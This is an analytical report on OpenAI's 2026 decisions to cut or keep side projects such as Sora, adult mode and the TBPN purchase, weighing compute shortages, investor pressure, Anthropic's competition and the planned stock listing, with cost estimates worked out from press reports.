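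Robotics gained people in March because Altman moved the Sora research team there. About 100 workers were already collecting data by teaching a robotic arm to fold laundry and put bread in a toaster, according to a Business Insider report that Rumage cites. A product that could do these chores was probably years away. By October Altman was also talking about using robots to build more enormous data centers, in the interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). Robotics could therefore help with OpenAI's shortage of compute, but only in the very long term.

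The jobs platform, which is meant to match employers with workers who know how to use AI, also remained on Rumage's active list in April.

### Advertising

OpenAI continued its advertising project while it cut Sora and other consumer projects. Altman had postponed ads in December 2025, but OpenAI announced in January that it would test them and began doing so in the United States on February 9. In March, it was still testing ads next to conversations in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT. Axios described the ads as a way to impress potential investors, not consumers.

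The ads were also meant to help pay for the free service. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that free users cost OpenAI at least $3.2 billion in inference. Even the low end of the group's range for yearly ad revenue, $2 billion, would cover much of the free service, and the high end would make it profitable. OpenAI therefore had good reason to keep its large consumer audience while looking for more business customers.

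### The purchase of TBPN

On April 2, about three weeks after the staff meeting, Simo announced that OpenAI had bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a talk show that streams live for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, the entrepreneurs John Coogan and Jordi Hays, interview technology executives and bang a gong to celebrate funding rounds. The show had around 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 YouTube subscribers, but they included many founders and investors, according to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), an NPR report.

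OpenAI did not disclose the price of TBPN. The Financial Times put it at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Drop Media's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI industry dialogue* (2026). Even $100 million would have covered more than three months of the losses that one unnamed source attributed to Sora.

In a message to staff published by OpenAI (2026), Simo wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us" and that OpenAI had a responsibility to help create a constructive conversation about AI. She reasoned that it made more sense to buy TBPN, a show that already did this, than to build one. She promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, but she also wanted its staff to help with OpenAI's marketing. The show would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs.

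The Information noted that the acquisition of TBPN, a technology talk show, contrasted with Simo's campaign against distractions. It reported that she had led the deal herself after a series of public relations stumbles. Some employees thought the news was a late April Fools' joke. Reuters' *OpenAI acquires technology talk show TBPN in surprise move* (2026) also described the deal as surprising, since OpenAI had just shelved Sora to concentrate on coding tools.

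Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told NPR that OpenAI seemed to be buying TBPN "in part because we like it and we can". She saw the purchase as an attempt to control the conversation among technology insiders, and warned that viewers might take the show less seriously if it began to look like public relations. Altman, who has known Coogan for more than a decade and invested in his first company, called TBPN his favorite technology show. He said he did not expect it to go easier on OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026).

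The promise of independence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the arrangement, because the same people are supposed to cover OpenAI freely, advise it on its image, and answer to the executive who manages its external relations. The purchase was a smaller distraction than Sora, since a talk show needs hardly any AI chips or engineers. But it still took money and some of Simo's time during the weeks when she was asking everyone else to focus.

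### What separated the projects

| Project | Decision in or around March 2026 | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | Closure | App closed in April and API in September; talks in October about passing the model to a start-up |
| Adult mode | Indefinite hold | No launch date in September |
| Instant Checkout | Shift from purchases to product discovery | Retailers use their own checkouts; agents can pay through ChatGPT Wallet since November |
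| Atlas | Merger into the superapp | Closed in August; functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension |
| Ive's device | Kept | In development; possible launch in 2027 |
| ChatGPT Health | Kept | Active in April |
| Robotics | Kept, with the Sora research team added | Part of Altman's data center plans in October |
| Jobs platform | Kept | Active in April, with a launch planned by mid-2026 |
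| Advertising | Kept | Tests under way in March |
| TBPN | Bought on April 2 | Part of OpenAI's strategy organization |

OpenAI entirely stopped work on two of these ten projects, changed the form of two others, and continued or added the remaining six. The retreat was narrower than the talk of ending "side quests" suggested, but the number of projects is a crude measure because Sora used far more compute than a checkout button.

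OpenAI kept the speaker, ChatGPT Health and advertising, which all depend on consumers, but canceled the version of Sora it was preparing for Disney's executives, so a preference for business customers doesn't explain its choices. Demand for chips is a good explanation for canceling Sora, but OpenAI also retreated from adult mode and Instant Checkout, which didn't need a video model.

Results explain somewhat better which projects OpenAI cut or kept. Sora's audience had shrunk and Instant Checkout had sold little, whereas the device and the jobs platform had not launched and so had no poor figures. Adult mode hadn't launched either, but advisers, staff and investors had objected strongly to it. Projects also fared better if OpenAI could build them into ChatGPT, as it did with Atlas's browsing functions, health and ads.

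The speaker and TBPN still don't fit, since both are separate from ChatGPT and neither had shown that it would pay for itself. OpenAI has not published criteria for its choices, which it made over several weeks, starting before Simo's speech. It may not have applied one rule to all of them.

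## Computing power as an explanation for the cuts

A shortage of compute has more support from OpenAI's own executives than any other reason given for the cuts. In March 2026 OpenAI did not have enough AI chips for everything it wanted to run. The same chips can run a video model or a language model, so chips making clips for Sora were unavailable to programmers using Codex or to business customers. This argument could count even against a product that covered its costs, because its chips could have been used for something else.

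OpenAI couldn't quickly end the shortage by spending more, because data centers take a long time to build. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, reports that the company's available compute, measured by the electricity it uses, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI had plans with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for about 26 gigawatts more, but the new capacity would only begin to arrive in the second half of 2026, so in March the company still had to manage with roughly what it had.

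### What OpenAI's executives and staff said

The Sora team was short of chips months before the closure. On October 30, 2025, a month after the app's launch, Peebles wrote on X that it had too few chips to keep the app's free limits as they were, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. His remark is useful evidence because he had no reason then to justify closing his own product.

OpenAI mentioned growing demand for compute in its March statement but gave no figures. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it’s pulling the plug on Sora* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted to move more of its compute to productivity tools. Some employees had been surprised by how many resources Sora received when demand for it seemed limited, according to PetaPixel's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, which doesn't include the number of chips involved.

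In his April interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman said of his top two priorities, the personal assistant and the AI for difficult tasks, "we are not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things". He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, and supporting both branches was hard with limited compute.

OpenAI's decision to keep ChatGPT's image generator and drop Sora fits Brockman's account well. Both products serve creative and entertainment purposes, but Brockman said OpenAI would keep investing in the image generator because it was popular and built on the GPT architecture. Improvements to the GPT models can therefore help the image generator too, whereas Sora needed its own research and training runs.

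The most specific claim about where Sora's chips went is that OpenAI reportedly moved them to a new model code-named Spud before announcing the closure, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Spud was reportedly meant for coding and business products, and Brockman described it as a new base model that drew on about two years of research. A base model needs chips to learn from large amounts of data, to practice solving problems by running over and over, to go through final adjustments, and to answer customers' requests.

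OpenAI can't have moved all of Sora's chips in March, because the app stayed open for another month and the API for six. The capacity that went to Spud may have been what OpenAI had set aside for the canceled video training run, although no report confirms this.

Altman gave a similar explanation in a July interview. He said that Sora "would have been super successful" but that OpenAI closed it to free compute for coding, according to short quotations listed in *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026). *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the closure to the amount of compute Sora used.

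Altman's prediction of success is doubtful, since the app had lost about half its daily users. A shortage of chips is also a more flattering reason for closing a product than a shrinking audience. But the executives' accounts are consistent with one another and with what Peebles wrote in October, so OpenAI probably didn't invent the shortage to cover up a failure.

The shortage also continued after Sora was gone. On September 10, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because of demand for its GPT-6 Astra model. Osmonbekov reports that Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, said this plan put the most strain on the company's systems. OpenAI had paused sign-ups for its $20 plan for a similar reason in November 2023. Turning away customers willing to pay $200 a month shows that OpenAI was short of capacity in September, but it is not evidence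 of how severe the shortage was in March.

### Why generating video takes so much compute

Brockman's other "branch" uses diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture or a clip. OpenAI has not published the full design of Sora 2, but a typical video model of this kind works as follows:

1. The software represents the clip in compressed form and divides it into patches. Each patch covers a small area of the picture for a brief moment.
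2. Every patch starts as noise, and the model estimates how to make each one a little clearer.
3. To keep the patches consistent, the model compares each patch with all the others. This operation is called attention, and it helps a dog that walks behind a tree come out on the other side as the same dog.
4. The model repeats the process for the whole clip, often dozens of times, until the noise is gone. The software then converts the patches into ordinary video.

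If the clip has N patches and the model makes K passes over it, the work is roughly K × (aN + bN²), where a and b depend on the model's design. The aN term covers the work on each patch separately, and the bN² term covers attention, which grows with the square of the number of patches because the model compares them in pairs.

Suppose a clip has 40 steps in time with 1,500 patches in each, or 60,000 patches in all. Attention involves 3.6 billion pairs of patches, and the model works through them many times in each pass. Doubling the clip's length gives 120,000 patches and 14.4 billion pairs, four times as many. If attention took up half of the original compute, the longer clip would need three times as much compute as the original, while two separate short clips would need twice as much.

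Higher resolution also adds patches. ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, could make 15-second Sora clips at 1280 by 720 pixels. Pro subscribers could make 25-second clips at 1920 by 1080. If the patches were the same size, a Pro clip would have 3.75 times as many and need about 14 times as much compute for attention, while the subscription cost ten times as much. Engineers can reduce the work by comparing only some of the patches or making fewer passes, so the actual difference in compute may have been smaller.

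Language models use attention too, but a short answer contains only a few hundred words or word fragments, and the model doesn't have to refine the whole answer dozens of times. One chip can also help answer many people's questions at once. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, each Sora clip needed far more processing than text or images.

Some text is also expensive to generate, however. By pursuing "high-compute users", OpenAI was replacing one compute-intensive product with another that customers were more willing to pay for.

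### Two estimates of what Sora cost

The Wall Street Journal's unnamed source put Sora's loss at roughly $1 million a day. No Film School's *OpenAI’s Sora Was Reportedly Losing Around $1 Million Per Day* describes the loss as "up to" that amount. It isn't clear whether the figure includes research and staff costs.

The other common figure is $15 million a day, or more than $5 billion a year. Forbes estimated it in the fall of 2025, when the app was new. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, told Forbes that a ten-second clip could cost OpenAI about $1.30. According to Windows Central, that assumes about 40 minutes of chip time at a little under $2 an hour. The 40 minutes can be spread over several chips at once, so the user doesn't wait that long.

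Mathivanan's price can be used to check both figures against the number of users. The table is based on three assumptions: the whole sum is spent on clips, chips rent for $2 an hour, and each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| | $1 million a day | $15 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second clips a day | about 0.8 million | about 11.5 million |
| Daily users of the app | 500,000 | 1 million, the peak |
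| Clips per daily user | about 1.5 | about 11.5 |
| Chips running all day | about 21,000 | about 310,000 |
| Share of OpenAI's 2025 compute | a little under 2% | about 25% |

The lower figure is plausible. Some people would have opened the app only to watch, but others made several clips a day, and Sora's website had users too. Longer clips and clips made with the more advanced Sora 2 Pro model would have cost more than $1.30 each, so the actual number of clips may have been lower.

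The $15 million figure is hard to believe as a typical daily cost. It would require the average daily user to make more than 11 clips each day, although many people use social networks mostly to look at other people's posts. By the time Sora closed, free users could make only about five clips a day. The figure would also mean that Sora used a quarter of OpenAI's compute when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The estimate is more useful as an indication of what heavy use could cost.

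The two figures also describe different periods, but the fall in users can't explain a fifteenfold difference. Daily users only halved, so the cost per user would also have had to fall sharply. More efficient software and tighter limits could have contributed, but the Forbes estimate was probably too high.

Later articles often leave out this uncertainty. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), an opinion piece, states as fact that Sora cost $15 million a day. Windows Central's summary of the Forbes article at one point gives the figure as $5 million.

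PetaPixel also writes, without giving a source, that Sora made only $1.4 million in total. That would cover less than two days of the loss the Journal reported. But most of Sora's revenue came from people who paid for ChatGPT Plus or Pro, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The $1.4 million may therefore count only purchases made in the Sora app. Any estimate of Sora's share of subscription revenue is a matter of judgment, because subscribers also got everything else in ChatGPT.

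### What else the chips could have earned

A loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, equal to 2.8% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue and 1.7% of its operating loss. Closing the Sora video app to save this sum would have done little to improve the company's finances.

The opportunity cost of using the chips for Sora could have been much larger. In October 2025, servers for paying users cost OpenAI about 30% of the revenue those users brought in. At that rate, $365 million of compute would support about $1.2 billion of revenue a year, roughly 5% of the company's annualized revenue in March.

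That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that enough paying customers were waiting and that serving them would cost no more than average. If serving people who run agents for hours took about 65% of revenue, as serving paying users did in January 2024, the same chips would support only about $560 million of sales. That is still more than Sora's reported loss, and far more than the app seems to have earned.

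Still, the table suggests that running Sora took less than 2% of OpenAI's compute. Moving that much to Codex would help, but it wouldn't end the shortage. The compute needed for the next video model and for a successful video product probably mattered more.

OpenAI had planned to offer video generation in ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users. If 1% of them each made one ten-second clip a day, the nine million daily clips, at $1.30 each, would cost OpenAI almost $12 million a day, or about $4.3 billion a year. They would also take about a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2025. The price per clip would probably fall, but people might also want longer and sharper clips. The Sora app was still small in March 2026, and OpenAI could afford it much more easily than the popular app it had hoped for.

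The shortage didn't make closure inevitable. Google and xAI also needed chips for their language models, but they continued with AI video while OpenAI cut what The Information called "server-intensive" side projects. Sora 2 Pro, however, ranked only 19th on a leaderboard of video models kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind models from both companies. To catch up, OpenAI would have had to pay for another training run without being sure of winning back users.

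### The changing plans for buying compute

OpenAI was also revising how much compute it planned to buy. It had spoken of spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure. In February 2026 it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, according to an unnamed person cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). Futurism saw the lower figure as an attempt to calm investors.

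The reduction may be smaller than it looks. The $600 billion covers spending up to 2030, but the $1.4 trillion covered commitments "in the coming years", and Ghaffary's article gives no end date for them. Part of the difference could be spending that OpenAI expected to make after 2030.

In *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In*, Tangermann connects Simo's campaign against side quests with the smaller plan and the shortage of data center capacity. The plan can't have caused the shortage in March, because a reduction announced in February would mostly affect data centers that did not yet exist. But if executives expected to have less compute in later years, the plan could have given them more reason to drop a product whose costs would grow with its audience.

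By July, OpenAI's plans were growing again:

- Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported the new total as a projection through 2030.
- An investor presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.
- In November Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated that the contracts OpenAI had disclosed would cost $614 billion by 2030. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, notes that delays or cancellations could reduce this.

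These totals aren't all comparable, because Moerdler added up known contracts, while OpenAI's projections can include purchases it has not announced. Even so, the known contracts alone would slightly exceed the $600 billion total that OpenAI gave investors in February, so the company could hardly have kept to that total without delaying or canceling some of them.

Altman's July interview helps explain the change. He said he had "badly undershot" on compute because he "got psyched out by the financial markets", according to Podcast Alpha. If so, the shortage resulted partly from financial caution and isn't entirely separate from investors' concerns. Podcast Alpha doesn't say which decisions he meant, but those that limited OpenAI's capacity in March must have come well before the February revision.

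OpenAI's later spending makes it less likely that saving money was the main purpose of the cuts. Late in 2026, the company was on track to use up $45 billion in cash that year, well above its forecasts, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI could have closed Sora to redirect its chips and still spent more overall. It might instead have tried to save money and failed, but its larger compute plans in July suggest that it had chosen to expand.

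### Why compute explains less about adult mode

Adult mode would have produced only text, and an erotic conversation needs about as much compute as any other conversation of the same length with the same model. OpenAI could have offered it through ChatGPT's existing models with some extra training, whereas Sora needed a separate family of models.

Adult mode could still have increased OpenAI's costs if it had led people to chat more. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, inference for free users cost at least $3.2 billion in 2025. If adult mode had raised their use by 5%, the extra cost would have been about $160 million a year, less than half of Sora's reported loss. Verified adults might also have bought subscriptions, offsetting some of that cost.

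Staff time was probably a bigger constraint, because the models and the age checks still needed work. But the company needed better age checks anyway to protect teenagers, so shelving adult mode saved only part of that work.

The risk to OpenAI's reputation explains the decision better than a shortage of computing power or staff time, because more chips would not have resolved the objections of its advisers and investors.

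## Investors' concerns and competition from Anthropic

Some investors objected specifically to adult mode. Reporters also described investors' doubts that OpenAI's revenue could ever cover its spending and their worries that Anthropic was becoming the better investment. OpenAI was asking many of these investors for money in the same weeks, so their opinions could have influenced the cuts.

### The spring 2026 funding round

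In a February 27 statement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI said Amazon would invest $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By March 31, when the round closed, others had added $12 billion, bringing the total to $122 billion and the valuation, including the new money, to $852 billion. The later investors included Microsoft, more than 20 investment firms and funds, and individuals who put in over $3 billion through their banks.

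OpenAI had lined up 90% of the funding round before Simo's speech on "side quests". The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026) reports that The Information already expected about $10 billion more by the end of March, so the round was on course well before OpenAI closed Sora.

GeekWire found in Amazon's regulatory filings that only $15 billion of Amazon's share was due at once. Amazon can pay the other $35 billion whenever it likes, but it must pay if OpenAI reaches an undisclosed milestone or files for an IPO and notifies Amazon. The commitment lapses at the end of 2028. OpenAI therefore had an unusual reason to go public, because an IPO would bring in $35 billion from Amazon on top of whatever new shareholders paid.

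Amazon and Nvidia provided about two-thirds of the round, and both sell computing power to OpenAI. When Amazon invested, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years. Both investors earn more when OpenAI buys more computing power, so they had less reason than an ordinary fund to push it to spend less.

OpenAI needed money because its losses were growing. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the research firm PitchBook, reports revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of nearly $7 billion, or about $77 million a day.

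OpenAI used up $8 billion in cash in 2025, according to TelecomLive's *OpenAI reduces spending plan by $800 billion*. In February 2026, it projected that it would use up another $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, OpenAI's funding round came to $87 billion, just enough to cover those two years if the projections held.

### What investors said, and what others said for them

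There is fairly good evidence that investors objected to particular products. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that investors had doubts about adult mode, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) links their nervousness to the scandal over xAI's Grok. The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026), a republished Financial Times article, quotes an unnamed investor who also complained about TBPN, the talk show OpenAI bought in April: "It's a distraction and it irks me." An OpenAI executive replied that the show was not a side quest because it didn't drain computing resources.

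No investor seems to have said publicly that OpenAI should close Sora.

Doubt that revenue could cover spending came mostly from writers and analysts. CTech wrote in March that pressure was mounting for a more sustainable business model ahead of a possible IPO, but did not attribute the pressure to any investor. Rolfes, who is an analyst, worked backward from the $852 billion valuation to find what a buyer at that price had to believe. The calculation assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year and that free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, grows by 3% a year after 2030. The company's value in 2030 is then

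free cash flow in 2030 × 1.03 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03),

or nearly 15 times that year's cash flow. With $95 billion of free cash flow, OpenAI would be worth about $1.4 trillion in 2030, which is equivalent to about $870 billion five years earlier. OpenAI was nowhere near this in early 2026, when its cash flow was negative.

The closest example of such doubt from an actual investor involves Nvidia, which signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had privately criticized a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business approach and worried about its competitors. *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’* (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Huang calling the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense". He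 also said Nvidia would invest "one step at a time". Its $30 billion investment the following month showed strong confidence in OpenAI but was less than a third of the original maximum. If the Journal's sources were right, the head of a major investor was complaining about discipline more than a month before Simo told staff to focus, though that doesn't prove he influenced her.

An investor who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that buying into OpenAI's latest round made sense only if the IPO valued the company at $1.2 trillion or more, about 40% above the round's valuation. That was harder to justify when Anthropic's most recent valuation was $380 billion. The investor thought OpenAI risked ending up "in no man's land". More than a dozen firms, including Sequoia, Coatue and Temasek, were listed as investors in both companies in early 2026. By the end of May, Anthropic's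 valuation had reached $965 billion, higher than OpenAI's.

Investors disagreed about Simo's new strategy. An early backer thought OpenAI should concentrate on ChatGPT, which had close to a billion users, and asked, "what are you doing talking about enterprise and code?" Another major investor approved of the cuts because OpenAI "had too many bets".

Friar, the finance chief, said that the idea that investors did not support the strategy "defies the facts", because they had wanted to buy more shares than the round offered. Her answer is weaker than it sounds, because the three largest investors had committed before the staff meeting. But Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had also predicted that OpenAI would be one of the "very big winners", according to Amazon. The critics spoke anonymously while Jassy and Huang praised the company in public, as one would expect from people who own a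 stake or are about to buy one.

The Financial Times published these comments on April 14, three weeks after OpenAI announced the end of Sora. They are good evidence of how investors reacted to the change, but not of what investors had asked for beforehand.

### Anthropic's position in early 2026

Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". By mid-February the company's annualized revenue was $14 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from about a dozen two years earlier.

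Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounted for more than $2.5 billion of its annualized revenue. Claude Code had been generally available only since May 2025, and its revenue had more than doubled since the start of 2026. Businesses provided over half of that revenue. In January Anthropic had introduced Cowork, which applies the same technology to office work and comes with 11 plugins for jobs such as sales, law and finance. OpenAI announced something very similar for Codex in June.

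Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to The Irish Times, while OpenAI's was $25 billion in February. But the companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the share Amazon or Google keeps. Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that this inflated Anthropic's figure by about $8 billion. A person close to Anthropic defended the method, and both companies say they follow standard accounting. Even without that $8 billion, Anthropic's annualized revenue would have more than doubled in three months.

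The most detailed picture of business customers comes from Ramp, a company that handles card and invoice payments for more than 50,000 American businesses. Each month it publishes the share of them that paid each AI company:

| Month of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |

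When Simo spoke, OpenAI still had more business customers than Anthropic. But *How did Anthropic do it?*, by Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reported that OpenAI's share had just had the largest monthly fall of any AI company since Ramp began counting. The shift was even faster among new customers. Anthropic took more than 73% of the spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), which used Ramp's data. Ten weeks earlier the two companies had split this spending equally, and in early December OpenAI had led by 60% to 40%. First-time buyers are a small group, since the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only about three percentage points between February and March.

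More businesses paid Anthropic than OpenAI in April, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. That month, 50.6% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI of any kind. The shares paying each company add up to 66.7%, so at least 16% of the businesses, or almost half of Anthropic's customers, must have paid both. Businesses that started paying Anthropic therefore did not always stop paying OpenAI. This fits what several Fortune 500 executives told Axios in March, that they did not want to settle on one model yet.

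Ramp accepts that its customers may be keener on AI than other companies, and its figures leave out free tools and employees' personal accounts. That omission probably lowers OpenAI's figure more than Anthropic's, because so many people have their own ChatGPT account. The Decoder points out that the index also gives a company that spends $20 the same weight as one that spends $2 million, and that it covers mostly American firms. The later rows may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because Ramp's June report implies that both companies' shares jumped by about seven points in May, which looks more like a data revision than a sudden rush of customers.

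The other common figures put Anthropic at 40% of what businesses spend on language models, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Rolfes gives them for the first quarter of 2026, but the 2026 data in the PitchBook chart are labeled as interpolated. The chart also draws on Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic, so Ramp's payment records are better evidence.

Kharazian was not sure why Anthropic was winning. Codex was about as good as Claude Code and cheaper, and Anthropic was so short of compute that it limited customers' usage. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become fashionable, helped by a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the US Defense Department. If that largely explained Anthropic's success, putting more chips and engineers into Codex would solve only part of OpenAI's problem.

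### Why a business customer is worth more

Businesses can fairly easily see how much a coding agent saves them by comparing its price with the cost of a programmer's time. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called coding "a domain with clearer ROI" (return on investment) in Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*, and said businesses offered larger and more predictable revenue.

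Figures from Rolfes help to show the size of the difference. About 41% of ChatGPT's subscribers cancel within a year, while OpenAI keeps 88% of its business customers. If the same share leaves every year, the revenue to expect from a customer is the yearly price divided by that share:

- An individual paying $20 a month brings in $240 ÷ 0.41, or about $590 before canceling.
- An employee on a $25-a-month workplace plan brings in $300 ÷ 0.12, or $2,500.

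The second result is approximate, because an employer can stay with OpenAI but cover fewer employees under its plan. Still, the workplace plan costs only a quarter more per month and brings in over four times as much in total.

OpenAI earned nothing from people who made free Sora videos. At the analyst's estimate of $1.30 for a ten-second clip, someone who made one a day would have cost the company about $39 a month.

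The heaviest business users spend far more on AI than any subscription costs. The top 1% of companies in Ramp's data spent about $7,200 per employee in August across all AI suppliers, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The typical business that paid for AI spent only $10.59 per employee in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Most of the money comes from the small group at the top, the "high-compute users" Simo hoped to reach.

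These sums are revenue, not profit, and agents that work for hours are expensive to run. One person who had worked on OpenAI's supply of compute told the Financial Times that serving businesses was "a much higher margin business". Rolfes calculates that OpenAI loses $40 to $50 a month on each paying user. But this estimate assigns all of the company's costs, including research and the free service, to its subscribers, so it doesn't show whether one more subscriber would be profitable.

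### Did closing Sora reduce OpenAI's legal risk?

Investors might also have welcomed the end of Sora because it made OpenAI less likely to face lawsuits. An Axios reporter argued in March that the closure removed "an entire category of copyright and safety exposure" before an IPO, but did not attribute this view to any investor or OpenAI executive. Sora had let people make unauthorized videos of public figures, and each new clip could have brought another complaint from a studio or a celebrity's family.

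The argument is reasonable for future videos, but closing the app did not cancel any claim over videos people had already made, and ChatGPT could still generate images of characters and celebrities. The lawsuits over users' deaths, which OpenAI had listed among its main risks, concerned conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI also gave up a partial solution to the copyright problem when it lost its license for Disney's characters.

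Axios added that agents would raise liability questions that courts had not yet settled. A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent with access to a company's email and files could send a confidential contract to the wrong customer before anybody noticed. The customer, the employer and OpenAI might then dispute who was responsible. A business can agree in advance how to divide such losses, which the public figures in Sora videos had no chance to do. But an agent's mistake at a large company could cost far more than an embarrassing video. OpenAI probably exchanged one kind of legal risk for another, and it is hard to say whether its total legal risk fell.

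### The case for staying a consumer company

The early backer who objected to "enterprise and code" had a good argument. ChatGPT had the largest audience of any AI app in March, with six times as many web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest, according to OpenAI. Anthropic's strongest market was coding, where OpenAI would have to win over customers who already had a product they liked.

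ChatGPT's popularity had also brought in business customers. Kharazian thought OpenAI's main advantage in selling to companies was that most people had first used AI through ChatGPT. In March OpenAI still led in every sector except software, finance and professional services, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). Given this lead, OpenAI could have made ChatGPT more useful to ordinary office workers before trying to win over programmers. It tried to serve both groups with ChatGPT Work, but several people familiar with its strategy told the Financial Times that Codex might eventually take priority over ChatGPT.

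Advertising could make the consumer audience much more valuable. OpenAI's ad test reached $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks, and the company projected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030. Rolfes is skeptical of the 2030 figure, since Google took around 17 years to reach $100 billion a year in ad revenue and Meta took around 15. To pursue a consumer strategy, OpenAI would have had to ask investors to wait, which is difficult for a company preparing to list while losing $77 million a day.

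The consumer business was also weaker than the early backer suggested in describing it as growing by 50% to 100% a year. ChatGPT's weekly audience peaked at 920 million in February and then slipped to about 905 million, according to Rolfes. Its share of visits to AI websites had fallen from 86.7% to 64.5% in 12 months. These declines could be a reason to look for growth elsewhere or to give ChatGPT more attention.

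Business spending has proved less dependable than it looked in the spring. The average price that Ramp's customers paid for AI models fell by 41% between March and late summer, and many companies were telling staff to use cheaper models by default. Spending per employee at the top 1% of companies fell by almost 10% in August, though Kharazian notes that many engineers are on vacation then. Anthropic was vulnerable too, because it earns more when customers choose expensive models they may not need. Kharazian pointed out this conflict of interest in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

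OpenAI did have one clear advantage in Anthropic's market, its computing capacity. It told investors in April that it had secured 8 gigawatts, a level it thought Anthropic would not reach until the end of 2027. Much of that was probably under contract and not yet running, since OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. But Anthropic was already turning away business for lack of chips. "Even if our model is less good, we can just serve it," a person involved in OpenAI's infrastructure told the Financial Times. While Anthropic's shortage lasted, OpenAI could use the chips it took from Sora to serve customers whose usage Anthropic had to limit.

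## The planned stock listing and the results since March

On March 17, 2026, a day after The Wall Street Journal's story on "side quests", CNBC reported that OpenAI could go public by the fourth quarter. According to PYMNTS, CNBC relied on one unnamed source for the date and cautioned that the timing could change. The CNBC report also included Simo's remarks to staff about the new strategy.

When the Journal reported the end of Sora a week later, it made the connection itself. It described the closure as one of several steps to refocus on business and coding "ahead of a potential initial public offering", in a sentence that PetaPixel quotes. The Journal gives the order of the two events there but does not say that one caused the other.

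Friar, the finance chief, said the same day that OpenAI had to be "ready to be a public company", which shows that executives had a listing in mind when they closed Sora. But preparing to list mostly means having reliable accounts and financial controls, which a company needs whatever products it sells.

OpenAI's statements about Sora mentioned focus and compute but not an IPO. That omission is only weak evidence that the planned listing played no part in its decisions about Sora. American securities law limits how a company can promote a share sale before registering it, so companies preparing to list tend to say as little as possible about it.

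### From the fourth quarter to 2027

The fourth-quarter date was earlier than OpenAI's original plan. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Friar was aiming for a listing in 2027 and that OpenAI could file in late 2026, according to Fortune (2025). In December 2025, Altman said he was "0%" excited about running a public company.

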